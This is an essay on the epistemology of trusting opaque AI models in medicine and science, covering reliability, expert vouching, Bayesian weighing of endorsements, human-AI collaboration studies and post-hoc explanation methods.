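- **Algorithmic transparency** is knowledge of the high-level rules that a program follows, such as "add up the prices and subtract any discount".
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code puts those rules into effect.
- **Run transparency** is knowledge of what the program actually did on one occasion, including what happened in the hardware.

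A storm simulation has algorithmic and structural transparency, but Humphreys worried about its lack of run transparency. A trained model has something close to run transparency, because its developers can record every multiplication in a run, although the record would be too long for anyone to read. It lacks algorithmic and structural transparency, because the developers don't know the high-level rules and so cannot say how the network puts them into effect. They understand the training procedure they wrote, but this explains only why the model fits the photographs, not what rule it uses to fit them.

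Duede sees little support so far for the assumption that the rules are in the network and that researchers will eventually find them, because nothing guarantees that the weights encode a theory people could state. Many existing methods show which parts of one picture affected one output, which falls well short of a general rule.

This defeats the demanding form of the reasons version, since no expert can retrace how the scanner reached its output and show that the process was sound. The failure is worse than for the four-colour theorem, where a mathematician can take any single case from the proof and explain why it is correct. The scanner's developers can check the arithmetic in any single multiplication, but the multiplication is not a reason to believe anything about skin. The undemanding form still holds, because a pathologist can examine the spot.

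### The physicist and the theorem

The remaining possibility is to believe the model as one believes an expert. Duede imagines a mathematician who tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist cannot follow the proof, but knows that the mathematician wrote it and is well regarded, and that other mathematicians have reviewed it. Duede accepts that these higher-order reasons can be good, because other people can examine the proof. If the whole profession believed the theorem because of its author's reputation, and nobody had a proof, the physicist would be relying on nothing.

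A patient may have similar reasons for believing the scanner. A regulator has approved it, a respected hospital uses it, and the company has published its results in a good journal. Unlike the physicist's reasons, these do not lead to somebody who has examined the grounds on which the scanner classified this spot, because nobody has. Duede is willing to suppose for the sake of argument that models have reasons. Even then, other people could not inspect those reasons and judge whether they were good, as mathematicians can with a proof.

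The argument is sound if the patient's higher-order reasons have to point to reasons about this particular spot. It is less convincing if they only have to point to evidence that the scanner is usually right about such spots. The regulator may have examined that evidence as carefully as a referee examines a proof. In Hardwig's terms, the chain then ends with someone who has the evidence, but it is evidence that the scanner is reliable. So the physicist's case counts against the reasons version, but adds nothing for or against the vouching version beyond the discussion of test scores.

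Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on trained models, and that their successes with deep learning are good evidence of this, but that the justification has to be of a new kind. The most promising candidates are techniques for studying models the way scientists study nature, by observation and experiment. Duede describes these techniques as immature and says little about how they would justify a belief.

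Grounds of this sort may not undermine the reduction. If a laboratory experiments on the scanner and works out where it fails, patients will learn this from the laboratory, so most users would get even this new kind of justification from experts.

### Who can take responsibility

The accepted view requires a trustworthy person who understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that no such person exists for an essentially opaque model. Scientists depend on the model as they depend on a colleague whose work they cannot check, but the model cannot take responsibility, and its developers do not know enough to take informed responsibility for it.

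The developers can answer for some of the value judgements in a scanner, such as how many false alarms to accept. But they cannot tell from the weights whether the false alarms will fall mostly on patients with dark skin, tattoos, or some feature nobody has thought of. They can test only for the groups they think of. Koskinen argues that choices like these can arise inside the model without anyone having made them, so there is no one whose judgement the user could trust.

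Koskinen considers whether a scientist and a model might form a single agent, with the scientist taking responsibility for the whole. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow such agents only if the person can notice when something goes wrong. A scientist will notice if the model labels a seagull a toaster, but may well miss a subtler mistake. Andy Clark drops the requirement because people do not monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that people usually take care when they first adopt a tool, but that with an opaque model neither they nor anyone they trust can fully work out what they are adopting.

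Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, disputes much of this. Peters first points out that many models in science are not opaque. A decision tree, for example, is a list of yes-or-no questions that anyone can read. According to Cynthia Rudin, whom Peters quotes, simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of naturally meaningful features. Age and blood pressure would be examples. This reduces the number of problem cases, but the skin scanner is probably still one, because its data are pixels.

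For the remaining cases, Peters distinguishes two possible meanings of "taking responsibility" for a system. It could require fully understanding how the system works internally, or only being able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Peters thinks that Koskinen needs the stricter meaning and that this meaning is untenable.

One of Peters's examples is a three-year-old boy. His parents do not know everything that goes on in his brain, which is more complicated than any existing AI, but they are commonly liable for the damage he does. The example shows that people can be responsible for something they do not understand, but not that this sort of responsibility supports belief. The parents may have to pay for a window the boy breaks, but that gives the neighbours no reason to believe what he tells them.

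Peters's other example is more damaging to Koskinen's argument. Researchers do not have full access to their own thinking, as Koskinen acknowledges. A biologist who sorts a thousand photographs of cells by eye cannot list everything that influenced each decision, and neither can anyone else. Biologists can obviously still take responsibility for their own classifications, so taking responsibility cannot require a full understanding of the process.

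Koskinen's original paper contains the beginnings of an answer. Scientists accept a colleague's claim because the colleague can offer a public justification, which others can examine and which need not resemble the thinking that led to the claim. Peters replies that researchers' stated reasons are often after-the-fact rationalisations, which colleagues accept if they are plausible and fit the data. Some software can already produce rationalisations of a model's outputs, so Peters sees no reason to treat models and researchers differently.

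Another possible difference is that people face consequences when they get things wrong. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) argues that people accept opaque human reasoning because social mechanisms stand behind it. For instance, a scientist who commits misconduct can lose their place in the community, whereas an AI agent has none to lose. As a technical substitute, the paper proposes recording how AI agents do their work in a form that others can observe. Sanctions explain why colleagues expect each other to be honest, but they help less with the biologist's unconscious habits, since they can't deter a mistake that the person making it is unaware of.

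Peters also thinks that Koskinen overlooks how much developers do. They choose the training data, test the model, attack it to find its weaknesses, and correct and constrain it. In *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?*, Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues similarly draw attention to the designers and modellers in neuroscience, whose role is easy to miss if one looks only at a model's outputs. Peters warns that if opacity meant developers could not be fully responsible, companies could excuse themselves by building systems they did not understand.

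In a reply published later in 2024 and quoted in *Living with Uncertainty*, Koskinen says the warning about excuses confuses different kinds of responsibility. Developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for making tools for which they cannot take informed epistemic responsibility. As for human opacity, what matters is that someone can describe the basis of a classification on request and explain the criteria for individual decisions. Scientists can make public everything that others need to evaluate a conclusion. Koskinen argues that explanations generated after the fact do not provide this for a trained model, so its opacity is not equivalent to human opacity.

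In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters compares a model whose developers cannot explain its outputs to a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. When asked to justify the diagnosis, the neuroradiologist points to amyloid plaques (protein deposits) in a particular region, and mentions having trained on thousands of scans and having a very accurate record. Peters thinks these are good public reasons, and that software can provide something similar by highlighting the part of the image that mattered and reporting the model's training and accuracy. We shouldn't demand a guarantee that the highlighted area really led to the model's output, since nobody can guarantee that the plaques really led to the neuroradiologist's diagnosis.

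The neuroradiologist, however, has two kinds of reasons. "I trained on thousands of scans" and "I am usually right" are higher-order reasons, and a model's developers can offer both on its behalf. The plaques are a first-order reason. Another radiologist can look at the scan and judge whether they are there and whether they indicate Alzheimer's, regardless of what actually led the first radiologist to that conclusion. If software highlights a region and a radiologist finds plaques in it, the radiologist now has the same first-order reason. If the radiologist finds nothing unusual there, the highlighting gives no reason to agree with the model and shows at most which region it was responding to.

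Peters is right that nobody needs to know the whole process, but as Koskinen argues, something is missing when a model picks up a pattern that no expert recognises. Whether explanations can supply what is missing is disputed, and the answer depends on how good the explanations are.

Peters ends by suggesting that responsibility comes in degrees. Developers may be fairly certain about some of the features a model uses and uncertain about others, and their responsibility could vary accordingly. This seems more accurate than holding them responsible for everything or nothing. The scanner's developers can answer for the photographs they chose, the tests they ran and the warnings they gave, but not, in Koskinen's informed sense, for the rule by which the scanner flagged this patient's spot. Koskinen's argument therefore defeats the strict answerability version of the reduction, which requires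 one person to understand the instrument and answer for all of it. It doesn't defeat a weaker version in which developers answer for what they could have known and controlled.

### The model as the expert

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, proposes that people should view the model itself as they view an expert. A doctor's diagnosis could be fully transparent to a patient only if the patient had something like medical training. Patients reasonably defer anyway, because institutions check who is qualified to practise. Ross argues that if transparency is valuable mainly as a sign of trustworthiness, people could accept an opaque model once they had established its trustworthiness in another way.

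Ross adapts Hardwig's conditions for deferring to an expert. Deferring to an opaque model may be acceptable if neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the same scale, if transparent models cannot practically do it, and if nobody can explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time available. The benefits must also outweigh both the downsides of failure and those of not doing the task at all. Ross notes that many existing uses of opaque models may not meet these conditions.

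Ross acknowledges that two features of human expertise, credentials and experience, are harder to reproduce. Professional bodies license doctors and can take the licence away, and people trust these bodies because they have a long record of success. Organisations such as the IEEE, an engineers' association, are developing standards for AI, but they have no comparable record. For experience, Ross tentatively suggests counting epochs, or complete passes through the training data, instead of years. This does not seem promising, because a model's hundredth pass through its photographs adds nothing to its record of being right about new ones, just as a student who rereads a textbook a hundred times has not treated a hundred patients.

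The other feature is agreement. When many experts reach the same opinion independently, a layperson has a good reason to accept it. Ross suggests building several models with different designs and different training data and seeing whether they agree. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they make different mistakes. Suppose three scanners each wrongly flag 10% of harmless spots. If their errors are independent, all three will wrongly flag only 1 in 1,000 harmless spots. But if half of each scanner's errors come from hairs across the spot, which mislead all three alike, all three will wrongly flag at least 50 in 1,000. Models with different designs can share mistakes, since Brown's patch fooled classifiers of different types.

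The analogy has a deeper problem. A cardiologist's reasoning is opaque to the patient, but other cardiologists can examine it and find mistakes, which is largely why the credentials mean something. Examiners can compare an opaque model's outputs with biopsies, but they cannot assess its reasoning. Duede's physicist and mathematician differ from a patient and a scanner in this respect.

A defender of Ross could reply that explanation sometimes fails between people too. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search through a network of knowledge. In the model, explanation can fail even when the explainer has complete knowledge and shares the listener's goals, and explainers who know more may find explaining harder. The paper concludes that people may always need to trust AI, but that need would not be evidence that AI is trustworthy.

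Other recent work also compares AI models with experts but sets stricter conditions for trusting them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that trusting an AI is rational if it meets the conditions for an epistemic authority, which include demonstrated reliability in the relevant field and transparency about its limitations. On this account, it is reasonable for users to withhold trust because of a poor record or undisclosed training data. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, treats Ross's argument as modelling. Bell presumes that current AI systems have no mental states and so cannot testify, but thinks that philosophers can learn about them by reasoning as if they did, as physicists use one system to model another. Conclusions reached this way hold only where the similarities are relevant. The scanner's record of being right is a relevant similarity to a doctor,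 but the scanner also differs in a way that matters, because it has no colleagues who can check its reasoning.

Ross's analogy still leaves the patient relying on people in practice. Somebody has to test the scanner, compare it with other scanners and withdraw its certificate when it starts to fail, and the patient has to take their word for the results. This is the vouching version of the reduction, with a certifying body in place of the engineers. The analogy would count against the reduction if it worked completely, because the patient would then be deferring to the scanner and not to the people behind it.

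## What an expert's endorsement adds to an unexplained output

A certifying body can tell a patient how often a scanner is right, but not why it flagged this patient's spot. The doctor who recommends surgery based on the scan usually can't explain the result either, but can still endorse it, and patients tend to take such endorsements seriously. How much an endorsement should raise the patient's confidence depends on what the doctor knows that the patient doesn't. In simple cases, probability theory gives an exact figure.

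### The maker's claim in numbers

Suppose, with invented figures, that a program reads chest scans for a lung disease that affects 1% of the people scanned. Its sensitivity (the proportion of sick people it flags) and its specificity (the proportion of healthy people it does not flag) are both 98%. Of 10,000 people scanned, 100 are sick, and the program flags 98 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 healthy people, which is 198. So only 98 of the 296 people it flags, or about 33%, are sick.

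Bayes' rule gives the same figure and makes it easy to add further evidence. It multiplies the odds of disease before the scan, 1 to 99, by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the person is sick divided by its probability if the person is healthy. For a flag, the ratio is 0.98/0.02, or 49, so the odds become 49 to 99, or a 33% chance.

This assumes that the maker's accuracy figures are true. Suppose instead that a patient is only 80% sure of them and thinks that, if they are wrong, the program is no better than a coin toss. The probability of a flag is then 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.884 for a sick person and 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.116 for a healthy one. The likelihood ratio falls from 49 to about 7.6, and the chance that a flagged patient is sick falls to about 7%.

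A modest doubt about the maker removes most of the flag's value as evidence, because a flag is itself a reason to suspect the program. A working program flags about 3% of people, while a coin toss would flag half. After seeing a flag, the patient should be only about 19% sure of the maker's claim.

The maker's honesty therefore seems to matter a great deal, as the reduction would predict, but the clinic can remove this doubt without asking the maker. If the program flagged none of its previous ten patients, it is very unlikely to be tossing coins, since a coin would give that result about one time in a thousand. A patient who learns this can go back to the 33% estimate. Subtler faults are harder to detect, because a program that missed half of the sick people would flag almost as many people in total as one that worked. To detect that fault, someone would have to find out who was really sick.

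### Second opinions, independent and copied

Suppose the maker's figures are true, and a radiologist who has not seen the program's result also examines the patient. The radiologist is right 90% of the time, whether the person is sick or healthy, and concludes that this patient has the disease. The likelihood ratio for this opinion is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The radiologist would diagnose the disease in about 88 of the 98 sick people the program flagged and in about 20 of the 198 healthy ones, so the chance that this patient has it rises from 33% to about 82%. If the radiologist had disagreed with the program, the chance would have fallen to about 5%.

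The radiologist is less accurate than the program and need not know anything about it. The patient gets the radiologist's testimony about the lungs, which happens to match the program's output.

A radiologist who reads the program's result and repeats it adds no evidence. They would agree whether the patient was sick or healthy, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of disease stays at 33%. If the radiologist repeats the result half the time and forms an independent opinion the other half, agreement raises the chance to only about 46%. The patient hears "I agree" in all of these cases and cannot tell from the words how strong the evidence is.

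Even if the radiologist hasn't seen the instrument's result, the two readings may not be fully independent, because the radiologist and the instrument can make the same mistakes, as scanners of different designs can. If they examine the same scan, an old scar on the lung could cause both readings to be wrong.

A result that radiologists have already seen often strongly influences their judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong.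 For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The product was simulated, so these figures do not measure how often this happens in hospitals, but they do show that experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by a wrong suggestion.

A model can also copy the doctor. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), clinicians pasted their opinion of each case into a version of GPT-4 that had been told to analyse the case independently before considering that opinion. In a sample of these cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the model's independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model had not seen the clinician's opinion. This suggests that doctors who want a second opinion from a model should ask for it before sharing their own.

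### What a reliability claim leaves out

The 33% figure is an average over everyone the program flags. Suppose one person in 50 has a scar from an old lung infection, and the program flags half of the healthy people who have one. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 198 have scars, and the program flags 99 of them. It also flags 99 of the other 9,702. That makes 198 false alarms, as before, so the maker's claim of 98% specificity is still true.

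But the 33% figure now fits neither flagged patients with a scar nor those without one. If scars are equally common among sick people, a flagged patient with a scar has about a 2% chance of having the disease, and a flagged patient without one has about a 49% chance.

A reliability claim describes a class of cases and doesn't account for what is unusual about a particular one. A radiologist who knows about the problem with scars can spot a scar on the scan and tell the patient that the flag means almost nothing. The radiologist can do this without knowing how the program works or having an opinion about whether the patient is sick. The vouching version of the reduction requires someone to establish that the reliability claim covers the case, and a doctor can often do this much better than a patient.

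Every patient belongs to many classes at once, such as people with scars, people under thirty and people with diabetes, and somebody has to judge which of these matter. A radiologist knows which ones are relevant to lung disease, but not necessarily which ones affect a trained model's output.

### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism is a general theory of what entitles people to believe an output that nobody can explain. Durán and Formanek proposed it for simulations in 2018, and *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends it to machine learning. On this theory, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. Durán means that the algorithm tends to be right over a suitable range of cases, not just that it has a good record so far.

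People recognise this tendency by what Durán calls reliability indicators, which come in three types:

- **Technical performance** includes error rates, tests on new data, and the past successes and failures of the methods used.
- **Scientific practice** covers how well the algorithm incorporates established concepts and theories, and the knowledge of the experts who worked on it.
- **Social construction** covers the debates, trials and replications through which a wider community accepts or rejects the algorithm.

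Expert knowledge is therefore one indicator among many, and Durán understands it broadly. It includes skill in choosing a model's settings. Durán cites an experiment by van Rijn and Hutter in which a deep learning model's final performance varied with the researcher who chose its settings. Expert knowledge also includes the knowledge of people who do not program. Physicians and chemists helped develop BenevolentAI, a system that identified an arthritis drug as a treatment for COVID-19. Such people can advise on a program and test it with little idea of how its code works.

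Durán illustrates the need for expert knowledge with a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. It classified more than 1,850 identity photographs as "criminal" or "non-criminal" with about 95% accuracy. Durán still considers it unreliable, because crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to what people know about them.

This verdict is surely right, but it doesn't follow easily from the definition. If the network were right most of the time, it would seem reliable whether or not it was connected to criminology. Durán's best answer is that 95% accuracy on one collection of photographs is weak evidence that the network is generally right. A criminologist knows of no reason why the shape of a mouth should show whether someone has broken the law, and so has good reason to expect the network to fail on photographs from elsewhere. Here the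 expert lowers people's confidence in a high score.

Durán also allows that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched the local doctors' judgement. The local doctors might have been wrong rather than Watson, but the mismatch shows that Watson's American record and the endorsement of American doctors were not enough to establish that it was reliable elsewhere.

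In Durán's computational reliabilism, unlike in the reduction, experts' competence matters because it helps to make the algorithm reliable, and a user could be justified without having any beliefs about the experts. In practice, a user who wonders whether an algorithm is reliable will usually have to ask someone, so the vouching version often correctly describes how people find out. But the theory offers little help when the indicators of reliability conflict because, as Durán acknowledges, it does not specify how much weight each should have.

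### Rare errors that are serious

Humphreys raised a more pointed objection in a 2020 talk, arguing that reliability cannot be just a matter of how often an algorithm is right, because a single outrageous mistake can show that it does not provide knowledge. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) calls such mistakes "statistically insignificant but serious errors" and agrees that they are a real problem. One example is the failure of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into its first flight, the software tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, but the value exceeded 32,767, the largest number this format can hold. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

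Durán makes four replies, which depend on the source of the error:

1. The error may be random, for example a fault that occurs once and not again. If a second run under similar conditions does not repeat it, users were unlucky and can go on regarding the algorithm as reliable.
2. Conditions may have changed. A face-recognition program that was reliable before the pandemic may misidentify people in surgical masks. Users should then suspend their confidence until people take off the masks or developers adapt the program.
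3. People may have been using the wrong indicator, as Wu and Zhang did when they relied on accuracy alone. Users may keep an indicator only until a better one that undermines it becomes available to them.
4. An indicator may be missing altogether. In that case, Durán gives the community's debate and scrutiny the power to overrule the other indicators.

The first reply does little for trained models, because a fixed model will usually repeat its mistake given the same input. No one could rerun the launch of Ariane 5 either, and Durán treats that launch as a case for the third reply. The second reply is more useful because it replaces an all-or-nothing verdict with a narrower claim about reliability.

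The fourth reply gives experts a role again. Durán's example is NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs. It flagged a patient named Kathryn because prescriptions for her pets were listed under her name. Kathryn, or a doctor who had checked her medical history, could have found the mistake and so had a first-order reason to reject this output. No figure for the system's average accuracy could have provided that reason. Durán concedes that this is a partial return to a human-centred epistemology, and recommends such checks only for critical outputs, since checking everything would defeat the purpose of the system.

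Humphreys seems right that the kind of error matters. If a radiologist once mistook a heart for a tumour, colleagues would doubt the radiologist's other reports, even if every one of them had been correct, because the mistake would suggest a lack of some basic understanding that colleagues had taken for granted. Similarly, a bizarre error by a model can reveal a whole class of cases in which it is likely to fail. But some errors are serious only because of their consequences. If a program misidentifies one suspect in 10,000, its next identification is still very probably right, but it may be wrong to send someone to prison on that basis alone. This is a reason to require further evidence before acting, and does not show that the program is less reliable than people thought.

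### What happens when experts work with models

Durán's fourth reply assumes that experts can tell which outputs deserve a second look. Researchers have tested this ability many times. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision.

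On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by nearly half a standard deviation. But when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by slightly more than half a standard deviation.

In one set of experiments, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two combined 90%. In the same experiments, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two combined 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to accept the AI's answer. If so, an endorsement from someone who can barely do the task adds little reason to trust the AI's answer, and letting that person overrule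 the AI makes the results less accurate.

Later medical trials mostly fit this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

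Everett and colleagues used the same kind of cases in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, but customised the model to compare its own diagnosis with the clinician's and to criticise both. Clinicians averaged 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they consulted the model after giving their own answer, and 85% when they could use it from the start. The model alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from the assisted clinicians. In the group that consulted the model after answering, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps went up in 52 cases and down in 12. The model clearly helped the clinicians, but a patient who already had its answer would have gained little, on average, from hearing that a clinician had reviewed it.

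Specialists seem to gain less from a language model than other doctors do. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

Average scores do not show whether doctors reject the outputs that are wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them a model's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether each citation supported the model's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 mistakes but also abandoned 23 correct answers.

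The most informative cases were those where the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, but the difference is large. It suggests that the physicians considered the evidence the model displayed rather than simply deferring to the model. Their endorsement was least useful when a citation appeared to support a wrong answer, which is when a patient would most need an expert to notice the mistake.

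Experts can also reject outputs that are right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with a model's help. Of these, 9.1% changed from wrong to right with that help and another 82.2% were right both with and without it, which leaves about 460 wrong diagnoses. The model's displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 cases. If the researchers counted errors in the same way for both, the pathologists gave a wrong diagnosis at least 340 times when the correct one was on the screen.

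### When the system is better than the doctors

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with physicians. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system was right in 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. In 325 more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

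Suppose one of these physicians endorses the system's diagnosis of a difficult case. If the patient's justification for believing the diagnosis came from the physician's own diagnostic ability, it would be poor, because the physician is usually wrong about such cases. But the patient has a good reason to believe the diagnosis, so the physician's agreement cannot be what justifies relying on the more accurate system.

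The physician's agreement can add something, as the radiologist's did. Assume for simplicity that the physician and the system make unrelated mistakes and never give the same wrong diagnosis. If they agree, the diagnosis must be right. If they disagree, the system is right about 76% of the time and the physician about 9%. But a patient who accepted only the diagnoses the physician reached independently would reject 64% of the system's correct ones. The physician's agreement can strengthen the justification the patient already has from the system's accuracy, but it can't be the source of that justification.

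Turning from the physicians to the makers does not help much. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, scored 78.9% on the difficult cases with only a short prompt. So most of the accuracy came from a model not built specifically for diagnosis, and nobody would believe a diagnosis because of the model developers' knowledge of medicine. Specialists might be a better choice. UA.News notes that specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard and that the study did not include them. If specialists do better than the system, a patient who can reach one has an ordinary reason to defer to a person.

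A defender of the reduction can give a better reply: experts vouch for the test procedure, not the answer. A timekeeper can establish that a sprinter ran 100 metres in under ten seconds without being able to run that fast. Similarly, a physician who could solve only a third of the cases can compare the system's answers with the correct ones and count how many match. The physician can then tell a patient that the system is usually right about cases of this kind, which is all the vouching version requires.

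The reply is sound, but it makes the details of the procedure important. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes the 2025 version of the test, in which a physician or system starts with a short case summary and asks for further details. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full record and reveals findings only on request. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) points out that if the record does not contain an answer, the gatekeeper may supply one that nobody observed in the patient. All exchanges are written, and the emergency cases include only patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. An expert who vouches for this procedure is vouching for the system's accuracy on written cases, and would need other evidence to vouch for it at a bedside. Microsoft plans a study with patients at a hospital in Boston.

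The procedure also needs correct answers to compare with. Libnanews reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 of them (18%), though the 71 may not have been typical. The experts supplied corrections that neither the system nor its makers had provided, and they could do so because they worked from the complete record rather than a short summary.

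This becomes harder as systems improve. Suppose the only reference for a yes-or-no diagnosis is a panel of specialists that is right 90% of the time, and a system whose errors are unrelated to the panel's is right 95% of the time. The system will agree with the panel in 86% of cases, because both are right in 85.5% and both are wrong in 0.5%. Anyone who treats the panel's opinions as the correct answers will conclude that the system is 86% accurate and worse than the specialists, when it is better. To discover this, the specialists would have to compare both sets of diagnoses with independent evidence, such as biopsies or the patients' later outcomes.

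## Whether explanations after the fact can supply the missing reasons

Specialists who compare a system's diagnoses with biopsies can establish that it diagnoses better than they do, but they still won't know what it picked up in the scans. Perhaps someone could find out later by studying the model or asking it. An expert could then give first-order reasons for a particular output, even though nobody had them when the model produced it. Research on X-rays illustrates how hard this can be.

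### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. They scored the networks by AUC, which for the label "Black", for example, is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The networks scored 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from the same collections as their training images, 0.91 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from other collections, and 0.81 on mammograms.

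Radiologists had generally assumed that X-rays do not show a patient's race. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience of chest imaging, to judge race from 480 X-rays. They did only marginally better than guessing. Yang and colleagues also examined a diagnostic model that nobody had trained to identify race. A simple classifier using the model's internal values identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78.

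Gichoya and colleagues tried to find out what their networks were using to predict race. They tested body size, disease and age, which all vary between groups, but body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together with about 0.65. They also tested bone density by clipping the brightest parts of the images, where bone shows up, and the networks still scored about 0.95. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine could predict race too. However, a network trained on data with the same mix of diseases in every group scored only 0.75, so disease may matter more than the other tests suggest, unless this network scored lower because it had less data to learn from.

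Gichoya and colleagues also looked for where in the image the information was. They cut X-rays into nine squares and found that one square was usually almost as good as the whole picture. They filtered out the broad shapes, leaving only fine texture, and the networks still did well on images that the co-authors could not recognise as X-rays. Even at a resolution of 4 × 4 pixels, the networks did better than chance. The researchers could not isolate any feature that explained the result.

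Other researchers have since found part of the answer. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) used only the percentage of pixels in each shade of grey. Their best classifier reached an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.99 for a network that had the full images. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) showed that the way hospitals take and process X-rays affects the predictions. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race predictions from ultrasound videos of the heart were less accurate, carried over poorly to other institutions, and seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between groups.

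To look for the cues, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *RadDiff*) trained a network to classify X-rays by race. They then had a system of AI models describe how the X-rays the network most confidently labelled White differed from those it most confidently labelled Asian. The differences were mostly in medical devices, such as catheters, and in signs of disease. Shen and colleagues conclude that race prediction depends largely on cues that are not biological. But a difference between two sets of X-rays need not be what the network used to tell them apart, which weakens this evidence. Their system also ranked the right difference first in only 47% of test cases with known answers.

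A network's ability to predict race also does not show that a diagnostic model uses race to detect pneumonia. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites work by Ben Glocker and colleagues in which diagnostic models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs. This suggests that the diagnostic models had learned to use race little, if at all. After four years of work, researchers have a list of cues that probably contribute to networks' predictions of race, but an expert still could not take one patient's X-ray and say why a network labelled it "Asian".

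### How software highlights features

Most tools for explaining an image classifier mark the parts of a picture that mattered. To make a saliency map, the software calculates how much the classifier's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It uses back-propagation, as in training, but applies it to the pixels instead of the weights. The map shows the pixels with the largest effects. It can miss parts that matter, because a score already close to 100% may hardly respond to a small change anywhere, even if covering the whole edge of a skin spot would lower it a lot.

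LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes larger changes. It divides the photograph into patches, hides random selections of them, and runs the model on each altered copy. It then fits a simple formula that gives each patch points, so that the total for the visible patches in each copy roughly matches the model's score for that copy. The formula describes the model's behaviour only for pictures very similar to this one.

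SHAP, from a 2017 paper by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, uses a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Suppose a skin scanner's score is 10% when the software hides both the border of a spot and an ink ring around it. The score is 40% with only the border visible, 30% with only the ring, and 90% with both. Revealing the border adds 30 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so SHAP credits it with the average, 45. Revealing the ring adds 20 or 50 points, so its credit is 35. The credits add up to 80 points, the difference between 10% and 90%.

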